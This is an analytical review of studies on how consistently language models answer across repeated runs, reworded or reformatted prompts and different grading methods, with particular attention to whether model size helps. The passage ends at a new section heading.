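Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature zero. Accuracy on the same task differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs. The models are old now, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest, but the two sizes of Llama 3 among them can be compared directly.

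Atil and colleagues counted a question as having the same text only if all ten replies matched character for character, and as having the same answer if all ten chose the same option. Averaging their results over the eight tasks, with solved examples in the prompt, gives:

| Model | Same text | Same answer | Typical accuracy | Right at least once in ten | Right all ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
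| Llama 3 8B | 43% | 77% | 59% | 66% | 53% |
| Llama 3 70B | 23% | 76% | 71% | 80% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 84% | 67% | 73% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 81% | 82% | 90% | 73% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 16% | 49% | 52% | 71% | 36% |

The larger Llama repeated its text about half as often as the smaller one, and GPT-4o repeated its text much less often than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Reply length probably explains much of this. Across the models and tasks, Atil and colleagues found that longer replies were associated with less agreement in both text and answers. On professional accounting questions, Llama 3 8B gave the same text every time for 52% of the questions, and the 70B model did so for none. Length would explain that gap if the small model often replied with little more than a letter while the large one included an explanation.

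The researchers ran all five models on servers they did not control. When they ran Llama 3 8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, its output was deterministic. So the figures in the first column reflect both the models and the servers they ran on.

Khatchadourian and Franco make the strongest claim that size reduces consistency. They ran five models 16 times on each financial task at temperature zero and counted the runs that produced identical text. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 100% on every task, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with about 120 billion parameters, scored 12.5% on every task. They conclude that larger models are less suitable for regulated work, where an auditor may need to reproduce a reply months later.

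Most of the evidence for that conclusion comes from gpt-oss-120b. Llama 3.3 70B was as consistent as the small models when writing database queries and client summaries. It was less consistent only on questions about banks' annual reports, where 12 of its 16 runs matched, and the difference between that and 16 of 16 isn't statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.10). The models also came from different developers, and one of the two small models ran on a local computer while the others ran in the cloud. The results are good evidence that gpt-oss-120b's outputs were hard to reproduce on that service, but weak evidence about the effect of size.

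Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, ran each prompt 20 or 30 times and divided the number of different replies by the number of runs. At temperature zero, the result was 0.24 for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. That corresponds to about five to seven different replies per prompt for gpt-4o-mini and two or three for Llama. (The measure can't reach zero, because even a model that always repeats itself produces one reply.)

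Hosting is a more obvious explanation for this difference than model size. Llama ran on a single GPU that handled one request at a time, while gpt-4o-mini ran on OpenAI's shared servers. The result shouldn't count as another case of the smaller model being steadier, because Nicholson describes gpt-4o-mini as the smaller of the two and OpenAI hasn't published its size. At a temperature of 0.7, where sampling matters far more than rounding, the difference disappeared and nearly every reply from both models was new.

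The clearest comparisons within model families come from Sarkar's *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026). The models read a prompt and listed its rules and conditions as labelled items. Most of the labels were already in the prompt, so the models mainly had to copy them. Sarkar measured agreement between two runs as the number of labels they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. This is less strict than comparing text, since the labels can match even if other details differ.

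On the 18 prompts that both sizes of gpt-oss completed, the 20-billion-parameter model averaged 0.77 and the 120-billion-parameter model averaged 0.39, a statistically significant difference. Mistral's 675-billion-parameter model scored 0.06 higher than its 8-billion-parameter model, but chance could easily explain a difference that small. The two MiniMax models had only two prompts in common and both scored perfectly on them, so this comparison gives no information about the effect of size.

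Sarkar then checked how well the ranking of all eight models held up across random draws of prompts. The larger gpt-oss came last in 99% of draws, but most other positions were unstable. Sarkar concludes only that making a model larger can make it much less reproducible, which seems right. Nobody can repeat the whole study, because the provider withdrew four of the eight models within ten weeks.

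The most striking result in both Sarkar's study and Khatchadourian and Franco's therefore comes from the same model, the larger gpt-oss. The two studies support each other about that model, but they aren't two separate findings about size. The difference may come from how the model reasons or how its hosts run it.

These studies give no reason to expect a larger model to repeat its text more often, and in the Llama, GPT and gpt-oss comparisons the larger models repeated theirs less often. Much of this difference probably comes from longer replies and shared servers, so someone who needs identical text would do better to use deterministic software than to choose a smaller model.

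### Answers are steadier when they are short

When only the answer counts, the two Llama models tested by Atil and colleagues were almost equally consistent, at 77% and 76%. The larger model was more consistent on college mathematics and on all four tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. It was less consistent on the other three tasks, which were exam questions in European history, public relations and accounting. The lack of any overall gain is a little surprising, because the larger model's typical accuracy was 12 points higher, and higher accuracy tends to raise agreement by itself.

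The last two columns of the table show how ten runs can change a score. The share of questions a model gets right all ten times is its worst-of-ten score. In general, a worst-of-$k$ score takes the worst of $k$ replies to each question and averages them across questions. For right-or-wrong questions it is the same as pass^k, but it also works for replies graded on a scale. It suits uses such as medical advice, where one bad reply can harm a patient and a good reply to the next patient doesn't make up for it.

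The larger Llama had a higher worst-of-ten score, 62% against 53%, so it is the better choice for someone who needs the right answer every time. But its disagreement rate, which is the gap between the last two columns, was also higher, at 19% against 13%. It got more questions right every time, and also more questions right only some of the time. GPT-4o likewise had a higher worst-of-ten score than GPT-3.5 Turbo and a higher disagreement rate, 17% against 12%.

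Worst-of-$k$ scores fall as $k$ grows, so, like disagreement rates, they are comparable only between studies with the same number of runs. They also mean little without the average score. On college mathematics, GPT-4o typically scored 69% but had a worst-of-ten score of 44%, while Mixtral typically scored 32% and had a worst-of-ten score of 3%.

In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer advantage for larger models. They asked open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, repeating each question ten times and telling the models to reply with a single letter. They counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine of its ten replies matched. At a temperature of 0.3, three small models were consistent on 53–79% of the questions, while three medium-sized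 models, with roughly 50 to 70 billion parameters, were consistent on 96–99%.

Part of that gap comes from training. Llama 3 8B was consistent on 53% of questions before it was trained to follow instructions and on 79% afterwards. The instruction-trained version is the fairer comparison for Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 98%. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1, which makes outputs more random, cut the small model's consistency from 79% to 50%, but the large one's only from 98% to 94%. The large model must have been putting nearly all of its probability on one letter for most questions.

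The larger model was also more consistent when it was wrong, so higher accuracy doesn't explain this result. The 8-billion-parameter model gave a consistent wrong answer to about 61% of the questions it got wrong, compared with about 95% for the 70-billion-parameter model. A user who doubted one of the larger model's wrong answers and asked again would nearly always have seen the same mistake.

The study also includes two sizes of IBM's Granite 3.1, tested before instruction training. At a temperature of 0.3, the 2-billion-parameter version was consistent on 24% of the questions and the 8-billion one on 63%. The instruction-trained versions can't be reliably compared, because the published figures for the 2-billion model are identical to those for a different 8-billion model at all three temperatures. This looks like a copying error.

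The results for the medium-sized models also call for some caution. Mixtral was supposedly consistent on 99% of the questions, yet its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the ten runs, compared with 0.1 for the other two. These figures are hard to reconcile, even though the nine-out-of-ten rule would allow a single run to go badly wrong. Pinhanez and colleagues also warn that larger models are more likely to have seen the test questions in training. A model would give a memorized answer very steadily but might be less steady on a new question.

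Atil and colleagues also tested Mixtral, and its answers agreed on only 49% of the questions even though the temperature was zero. The studies used different questions, and Atil and colleagues required all ten answers to match, but these differences probably don't fully explain so large a gap. The length of the replies may matter more. A model that replies with one letter makes a single choice, but if it writes a few sentences first, a different word early on can lead it to a different option. A larger model that explains itself more has more chances for this to happen.

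Larger models probably do give the same answer more often when the reply is only a letter or a few words, and not just because they are more accurate. There is no clear evidence that size helps when a model writes out its reasoning first. None of these comparisons includes the strongest recent models, which tend to reason at length before they answer, so the single-letter results are a poor guide to how consistent those models would be.

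## Are larger models less affected by a reworded or reformatted prompt?

Rewording usually affects larger models less on questions they can mostly answer. On harder questions, or when the format changes instead of the wording, size helps much less reliably. The best-controlled test, by Faghih and colleagues, covers 13 models, including six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It uses two factual tests, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (harder competition problems).

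GPT-4.1-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, wrote the paraphrases. A paraphrase counted only if it shared less than 80% of its words with the original question and passed two checks of its meaning, one by GPT-4.1-mini and one by a model that tests whether one sentence implies another. This left an average of 8.4 paraphrases per GSM8K question. With reasoning mode off, the Qwen3 models had these disagreement rates:

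| Parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.6% | 27.1% | 41.1% | 8.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 21.5% | 39.2% | 47.2% |
| 4 billion | 23.1% | 14.6% | 47.4% | 43.1% |
| 8 billion | 20.8% | 9.1% | 31.4% | 35.6% |
| 14 billion | 17.2% | 6.3% | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| 32 billion | 16.5% | 12.3% | 25.8% | 35.5% |

On every test except SimpleQA, the largest model gives inconsistent answers much less often than the smallest. Nearly all of that improvement occurs by 14 billion parameters. The two largest models also differ in training, so comparing them is a poor test of the effect of size.

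The trend is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Other figures in the paper's appendix imply higher disagreement rates on all four tests, including a fall from about 65% to 29% on GSM8K. The appendix is probably right. On TruthfulQA, for example, the 32-billion-parameter model answered 31.4% of the questions correctly under some wordings but not all. By the paper's definitions, each of those questions is a disagreement, so the rate can't be as low as the reported 25.8%.

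### Why SimpleQA looks so different

SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, and even the largest Qwen3 model got only 4.2% of the original questions right. Declining to answer has its own grade, so a model that always declined would be perfectly consistent. The smallest model came close, declining 90% of the original questions and 96% of the paraphrases, which explains its disagreement rate of 8.2%.

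The 1.7-billion-parameter model declined to answer 62% of the original questions and answered 37% wrongly. It often guessed under one wording of a question and declined under another, which counts as a disagreement. The 32-billion-parameter model guessed more, answering 68% wrongly and declining 28%. Rewording changed whether its answer was right for only about 7% of the questions, so at least four fifths of its disagreements were between a wrong answer and no answer.

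The same thing happens with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 got 38% of the questions right and had a disagreement rate of 30%, while GPT-4.1-mini got 16% right and had a disagreement rate of 18%. GPT-4.1-mini's rate was lower mainly because it was so often wrong. It gave a wrong answer to 80% of the questions and declined only 4%, and the measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

For the mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues also used a stricter measure that counts different wrong numbers as different answers. On GSM8K, the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of a problem lead to different numbers fell from 42% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 11% for the largest. The chance that one wording leads to a right answer and the other to a wrong one fell from 23% to 9%. Right-or-wrong grading therefore misses much more of the small model's inconsistency than of the large model's.

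### Does size help beyond raising accuracy?

The largest Qwen3 model scored 94% on the original GSM8K questions and the smallest 63%, so some of the fall in disagreement comes from higher accuracy alone. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this, stays between 0.51 and 0.54 at all six sizes when calculated from the published figures. On this test, which showed the clearest fall in disagreement, the larger models are therefore about as consistent as their accuracy would predict.

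On SimpleQA, the larger models switch between guessing and declining more often than the smallest one, which raises their disagreement rate. But kappa rises too, from about 0.3 for the smallest model to 0.5 at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.66 at 32 billion, so whether the larger models guess or decline depends more on the question and less on its wording. Kappa also rises on TruthfulQA, from 0.64 to 0.76. On MATH-500 it varies between 0.69 and 0.86 without a steady trend.

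Correct answers to obscure questions also become less fragile. Of the SimpleQA questions that the 8-billion model got right on the original wording, it failed 61% when graded by the most common result across all wordings. The figure was 48% for the 14-billion model, 33% for the 32-billion model and 11% for GPT-4.1. (The Qwen3 percentages are rough, since each rests on only 30 to 50 questions.)

Faulty paraphrases may hide some of the benefit of size on GSM8K. Human checkers agreed with the automatic filter on 92.4% of the GSM8K paraphrases, the lowest share of the four tests. If a paraphrase changed the problem, the study would count a sensible answer to the changed problem as an error. That may be why Qwen3 models of every size lost about 4 to 6 points of average accuracy on the paraphrases.

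Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis, keeping only paraphrases that both GPT-4.1-mini and the stronger GPT-5 accepted. They report the mismatch rate, the share of questions for which the most common grade across the wordings differs from the grade on the original. With the stricter filter, the rate fell from 4.1% to 2.9% for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but rose slightly for the smallest Qwen3 model, from 17.7% to 18.8%. Bad paraphrases therefore explain a good part of the better models' apparent sensitivity but little of the small model's, so the flat kappa on GSM8K probably understates the effect of model size.

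### The best and worst wordings

Best-case accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right under at least one wording, and all-paraphrases accuracy is the share it gets right under every wording. They are the equivalents of pass@k and pass^k for changes in wording. On TruthfulQA, the Qwen3 results included:

| Parameters | Original wording | Best case | All paraphrases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
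| 0.6 billion | 20.4% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 34.6 points |
| 4 billion | 35.7% | 63.0% | 16.9% | 46.1 points |
| 32 billion | 65.2% | 75.5% | 44.1% | 31.4 points |

The largest model is much the best choice for someone who needs a right answer however they phrase the question. It gets five times as many questions right under every wording as the smallest model does. But the share of questions on which the wording decides between success and failure is only 3 points lower, and it is higher in between. (All-paraphrases accuracy on GSM8K is harder to use, because the paper gives it as 67.9% in one place and 86.0% in another for the 32-billion model. The lower figure fits the rest of the appendix.)

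Faghih and colleagues interpret best-case accuracy as a sign of what a model knows but can't reliably retrieve, since a lucky guess is unlikely when the answer could be almost anything. This is convincing for questions about obscure dates but less so for TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, because a model may be marked correct just for denying the misconception. Best-case accuracy also rises with the number of paraphrases, so no single value of it can measure how much a model knows.

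### Reasoning mode and self-paraphrasing

Turning on reasoning mode lowered the mismatch rate at all six model sizes on three benchmarks. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 4.1% to 3.1% on GSM8K, from 6.2% to 2.1% on MATH-500 and from 13.7% to 9.5% on TruthfulQA. Reasoning sometimes lowered the rate more than a large increase in size did. On MATH-500, the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a mismatch rate of 1.6% with reasoning, compared with 6.2% for the 32-billion-parameter model without it. The smaller model also got 98% of the original problems right, so its answers had little room to vary.

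With reasoning on, the mismatch rate on SimpleQA rose at four of the six sizes, including from 15.0% to 20.5% at 32 billion parameters. Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned, and it didn't raise the largest model's accuracy. The smallest model's mismatch rate rose the most, from 9.1% to 28.4%. With reasoning on, that model declined to answer 38% of the original questions, down from 90%, but still got under 1% right.

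These comparisons don't cover exactly the same questions. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the TruthfulQA results include 388 questions without reasoning and 275 with it. If the missing questions were harder to grade, their answers may also have been less stable.

Faghih and colleagues also tried a simple remedy called self-paraphrasing, in which the model writes several paraphrases of a question and then uses them all to give one answer. On part of SimpleQA, this increased correct answers in six of seven models, but in five of those six, wrong answers rose by far more. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and its wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%. Qwen3 8B's correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0% and its wrong answers from 48.3% to 76.3%.

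For most of these models, the method mainly increased guessing, though the paper describes it as reducing noise. GPT-4.1 was the exception, with a 2.4-point increase in correct answers and almost no increase in wrong ones. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the answers became less dependent on the user's wording.

### Changes of format

A change of format leaves the question's words alone and alters what surrounds them, such as labels, punctuation and line breaks. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, compared the two kinds of change using an index based on probabilities instead of grades. Take $N$ versions of a prompt, $x_1,\dots,x_N$, and the model's replies to them, $y_1,\dots,y_N$. If reply $y_j$ is $L_j$ tokens long, the index for that prompt is

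$$\psi=\underset{i\neq j}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\left|\log P(y_j\mid x_i)-\log P(y_j\mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}.$$

The average covers every ordered pair of different versions. Each term measures how much the probability of a reply changes when another version of the prompt replaces the one that produced it. Dividing by $L_j$ makes short and long replies comparable. A model's POSIX index is the average of this value over all prompts in a test, and it is zero if switching versions never changes the probability of a reply. With natural logarithms, an index of 0.69 means the probability typically changes by a factor of two per token.

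For each prompt, Chatterjee and colleagues made 20 versions with spelling errors, 20 with a different template and 20 with different wording. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on Alpaca, a set of open-ended requests. The mixed columns below combine all three kinds of change.

| Model | MMLU, reworded | MMLU, new template | MMLU, mixed | Alpaca, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
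| OLMo 1B | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.19 | 1.67 | 1.13 | 0.45 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.16 | 1.12 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.09 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama-2 7B chat | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2 13B chat | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The larger OLMo model was nearly twice as sensitive as the smaller one on MMLU. In the Llama-2 family, the larger models were less sensitive to rewording and spelling errors on both tests, with or without chat training. But new templates affected the larger models slightly more than the smaller ones on MMLU, where templates had by far the largest effect of the three kinds of change.

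The index also penalizes a model more for changing its answer when it is confident. Suppose one wording leads a model to answer A and another leads it to answer B. If the model gives its chosen letter 55% and the other letter 45% in both cases, the index is 0.20. If it gives them 95% and 5%, the index is 2.9, almost 15 times as high, even though a user would see the same change of answer. A small model that can hardly tell the options apart may therefore get a low score, which could partly explain OLMo 1B's result. The POSIX index and the disagreement rate can also rank two models differently without either being wrong.

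Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, used a simpler measure, the average difference in score between two prompts for the same question. For right-or-wrong answers, this is the chance that one prompt succeeds and the other fails. They wrote 12 prompts for each of four tests. Some were plain, and others assigned the model a role, made an emotional appeal or specified the form of the answer. Of the eight open models, Llama 3 70B was the least sensitive to the choice of prompt. Two small models, InternLM2 7B and Llama 3 8B, came next, while the Qwen1.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters were about equally sensitive.

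GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were two of the strongest commercial models of the time, but they were less consistent than the Llama 3 models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Two prompts for the same problem gave different outcomes 15% of the time with GPT-4o and 14% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 10% for Llama 3 8B and 7% for Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o solved 80% of the problems on average and Llama 3 8B only 55%, so GPT-4o's higher accuracy should have made it the more consistent of the two.

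Zhuo and colleagues looked at individual problems and found that Llama 3 70B tended to fail its hard problems under every prompt, whereas GPT-4o often solved a hard problem under some prompts and failed it under others. They describe this as a choice between "unstable geniuses" and "stable mediocrities". For a programmer who can run the code and try again, GPT-4o's inconsistency is better than failing every time.

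Size also made little difference on open-ended requests. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, a GPT-4 judge compared each reply with a reference reply and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Rewording a request changed the score by an average of 0.27 for Llama 3 8B and 0.26 for Llama 3 70B. The two models' scores differed from each other by an average of 0.28, only slightly more, though some of all these differences may be noise from the judge.

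The most recent evidence on format comes from models that answer questions about images. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, combined four ways of labelling the options (such as A/B/C/D or 1/2/3/4), four punctuation styles and three ways of separating one option from the next. They ran every model with all 48 combinations and controlled for the order of the options. On V\*Bench, one of their five tests, the accuracies were:

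| Model | Average | Lowest | Highest | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 77.4% | 72.7% | 81.7% | 9.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 80.5% | 78.9% | 81.5% | 2.7 points |
| Gemma-3 4B | 34.4% | 32.3% | 36.3% | 3.9 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 45.1% | 41.8% | 47.7% | 5.9 points |
| GPT-5.2 nano | 59.7% | 57.2% | 61.4% | 4.2 points |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 70.1% | 67.6% | 71.8% | 4.2 points |

Prompt format affected the larger model less than the smaller one in the Qwen family, more in the Gemma family, and equally in the GPT-5.2 family, assuming mini is larger than nano. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still beat the 32-billion-parameter one under seven of the 48 formats. The paper's text gives the spread for Qwen2.5-VL 7B as 7.1 points, which doesn't match the lowest and highest values in its table.

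Tokenization may explain why larger models aren't reliably less sensitive to formatting. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, might split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the token "A", which the model has to output as its answer, never appears in the prompt. Rosenthal and colleagues found that several models were less accurate with formats that caused this. Gemma-3's tokenizer kept the letter separate in every format, and the smaller Gemma-3 varied least of the seven models in their main experiment. Models in one family usually share a tokenizer, so a larger model receives the same awkward tokens as a smaller one, though it may learn to handle them better.

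### What older studies found, and what has changed

Early studies reported large differences in performance between equivalent prompts. Sadrieh (2026) summarizes several of them in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam. Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting details such as separators, capitalization and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. Cao and colleagues (2024) found that in the Llama-2 chat family, the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 at 7 billion parameters to 0.156 at 70 billion, even though average performance improved. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 9.4% with its worst prompts, about 45 points below its score with the best ones.

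Zhou and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) reported that larger models gave more stable results when the prompt's wording changed, although the results still varied in some cases.

The figures of 76 and 45 points are differences between extremes, so we can't infer much from them about what happens when a typical user rewords a typical question. Newer work mostly measures the effect of ordinary rewording. In the tests by Faghih and colleagues, average accuracy usually differed by less than 5 points between the original questions and the paraphrases, and never by more than 7.3, even though many individual grades changed. The checks on meaning matter because without them we can't tell whether the model is unstable or the paraphrase changed the question's meaning.

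Sadrieh's own experiments, on four models from two families at two sizes, help explain why the averages move so little. On average, 54% of the variability in individual results came from how particular prompt templates interacted with particular examples, and on two language-understanding tests the share was over 70%. A template that hurts one example may help another, and few templates are best or worst for everything. Searching for one good template can therefore solve only part of the problem, whatever the size of the model.

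### Training for robustness

Instead of making a model larger, developers can train it on many phrasings of each instruction. The usual method calculates how each phrasing would change the model's parameters and applies the average. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings produced changes in opposite directions. These conflicts cancelled about a fifth of the total size of the changes.

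Sadrieh resolves these conflicts before averaging. One version, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest changes, finds the direction in which most of the phrasings move each parameter, and averages only the changes in that direction. Another version, Prompt-DARE, drops changes at random and scales up the rest to compensate. When training updated all the parameters, these methods nearly halved the variance between phrasings on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy.

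Two established methods add a training penalty for inconsistency. One penalizes differences in the model's output probabilities across phrasings of a prompt, and the other penalizes differences in its internal representations. Their benefits didn't carry over to tasks unlike those used in training. Simpler training on many phrasings, without the penalty, raised accuracy the most but didn't reliably reduce variance across phrasings.

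These results make it harder to attribute differences in sensitivity to size alone. If a change in training method can halve a model's sensitivity without adding a parameter, two models in a family may differ in sensitivity because their developer trained them differently. This is a particular problem for chat models. In the POSIX tests, OLMo 7B with instruction training had a sensitivity index of 0.83 on reworded MMLU questions, compared with 0.19 without it. That difference is far larger than any effect of size on sensitivity to rewording in the same study.

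### Wording, format and difficulty

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from the kind of change they make to the prompt. The results that favour larger models mostly involve rewording, as in the Qwen3 and Llama-2 families. To give the same answer to a paraphrase, a model has to recognize that two sentences mean the same thing, and more capable models should be better at that. Sensitivity to formatting, such as a bracket or a line break, depends less on understanding, and the results differ between model families. OLMo doesn't fit this explanation, because its larger model was more sensitive to rewording as well as to formatting.

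Difficulty probably explains much of the rest, because wording matters most on questions that are neither easy for a model nor far beyond it. On TruthfulQA, the gap between best-case and all-paraphrases accuracy was widest for a mid-sized Qwen3 model. GPT-4o was inconsistent on programming problems that Llama 3 70B simply failed. Larger models will therefore tend to look more consistent on easy problems, but may not on problems near the limit of their ability. The larger Gemma-3 model may be an example, since its accuracy on V\*Bench was closer to 50%.

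It is harder to say whether newer generations have become steadier. Size made little difference in Qwen1.5 and a large difference on three of the four tests in Qwen3, but the two studies used different questions and changed the prompts in different ways. Some of the sensitivity they measured may also come from how they graded the answers. Chatterjee and colleagues and Zhuo and colleagues both found that worked examples in the prompt reduce sensitivity, so a model that seems sensitive when given only a question may be steadier in an application that supplies examples.

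## How much of the measured prompt sensitivity comes from the grading?

Grading accounts for most of the largest swings in benchmark scores that researchers have attributed to the prompt, at least in the few tests where they have checked. A prompt that changes the form of a reply can change the mark the grader gives it, even when the answer is the same. Grading accounts for much less of the variation in individual answers.

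### How a correct answer gets a wrong mark

One older way of grading multiple-choice questions doesn't use a written reply at all. The tester reads off the probability that the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text, and counts the likeliest option as the model's answer:

$$\hat a=\underset{a\in\{A,B,C,D\}}{\arg\max}\;P(a\mid\text{prompt}).$$

This works well when the model is about to write an answer letter. But if a new template asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option B", the model puts nearly all its probability on "I", leaving very little for the four letters. The most likely of the four may not be the letter the model would have written at the end of the sentence.

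The other older method lets the model write a reply and then searches it for a fixed pattern, such as a letter after the words "The answer is". If a new prompt leads the model to write "I'd go with B", the search finds nothing and the grader marks the reply wrong, even if B is correct. For open questions, a program may instead count the words that the reply shares with a reference answer. A common score, F1, combines the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply. "Fifty years" gets an F1 of 0.5 against the reference "50 years" because only one of the two words matches.

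### What changes with a better grader

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared these methods with an LLM judge, a language model that receives the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply matches the correct answer. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, always taking the most likely next token. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.0 Flash also served as the judge.

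The most extreme result is for Gemma-2 9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under likelihood grading, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so under some templates the likelihood method was probably not detecting the model's answer at all.

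The grading method also affected which model came out ahead. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two templates put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. Averaged over all pairs of templates, the correlations on the multiple-choice tests were:

| Benchmark | Likelihoods, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
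|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The middle column is the fair comparison, because adding three stronger models that nearly always rank highest raises the correlation without making the closely matched models any easier to rank. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the order of the four open models still depended a good deal on the prompt template.

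A careful set of rules can grade answers as well as a language model. For the MATH benchmark, Hua and colleagues used a program that simplifies expressions and checks whether they are mathematically equal. The rank correlation was 0.96 whether this program or a language model did the grading. The problem is therefore crude rules, which can be replaced with better rules or with a language model.

They also tested two older models, to see whether newer ones were just less sensitive to prompts. Grading with the judge cut the standard deviation from 14.1 to 1.8 points for Llama-2 7B chat and from 3.9 to 1.0 points for Mistral 7B. Llama-2's average score rose from 37% to 56%, which means the older method had been rejecting many correct answers. Some of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier years therefore probably came from the grading rather than the models, though two models are too few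 to say how much.

These templates change the instructions, the option labels and the requested answer format, but not the question. On the factual test SimpleQA, for example, most of them only add a sentence such as "Channel your inner detective" before the question. Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves, so the result doesn't explain away the disagreement they found.

### Stable scores can hide changing answers

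Hua and colleagues compared the judge's marks with those of three students, who marked one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The judge agreed closely with the students' majority mark, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.92 overall. Kappa was lower, at 0.67, on NarrativeQA, which asks about novels and film scripts, but the students agreed with each other only about as well there.

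From these marks, Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have "minimal impact on the answer correctness". That seems too strong. The share of questions with the same mark under all 12 templates was:

| Benchmark | Model | Same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 9B | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 9B | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
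| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 9B | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

The disagreement rate was therefore 27% overall and 48% on GPQA Diamond, with people doing the grading. These figures are rough because each benchmark had only 50 questions, which gives the GPQA figure a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The measure is also strict, since it counts a question as a disagreement unless all 12 marks are identical. The Fleiss' kappa of 0.67 on GPQA implies that two randomly chosen templates gave different marks on at most 16% of the questions, which is still a lot for a user who asks once.

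As with GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, the gains and losses mostly cancel in the total. To see how much variation should remain, let $p$ be the share of templates under which a model gets a question right, and suppose that changes on different questions are unrelated. On a test of $n$ questions, the standard deviation of the score across templates is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{n}}.$$

For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, an accuracy of 90% and a kappa of 0.77 give an average $p(1-p)$ of about 0.021. The test set has about 1,200 questions, so the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.4 points, compared with the observed 0.5. Unrelated changes on individual questions can therefore account for nearly all the variation that remained, and no template seems to have been much better than the others for this model.

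By the same formula, a model's score can be stable even when many of its answers change with the template. If a model got each of a fifth of those 1,200 questions right under half of the templates, the standard deviation of its score would be only about 0.6 points. Someone building a leaderboard can ignore variation that small, but someone relying on a single answer needs to know whether it depends on the template.

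### When a model may write only one token

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, tested seven models with both restricted and free answers. They added one word to the end of each of 900 questions from ARC-Easy, GSM8K and MMLU. The word was polite ("kindly"), random ("banana") or negative. The negative words had three levels, from mild words to obscene insults. In the main experiment, the models could write only one token.

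Testing seven models with five kinds of word gave 35 comparisons with the original questions. Accuracy fell significantly in 24 of them when the models gave one-token answers, but in only four when they could answer freely. At the usual 5% level, one would expect about two significant results by chance. A random word cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 59.1% to 45.9% with one-token answers, but only from 79.4% to 77.7% with free-form answers.

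Some of that difference probably comes from the form of the answer. A model limited to one token can't give an answer if it uses that token to respond to "banana". But a free answer also gives the model room to work through the problem, which could make its answer less sensitive to the added word. Shimgekar and colleagues don't explain how they graded the free answers either, so their results can't separate the effect of grading from the effect of reasoning, but they do show that a test with one-token answers is a poor guide to how much an added word matters in ordinary use.

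### Paraphrases that ask something else

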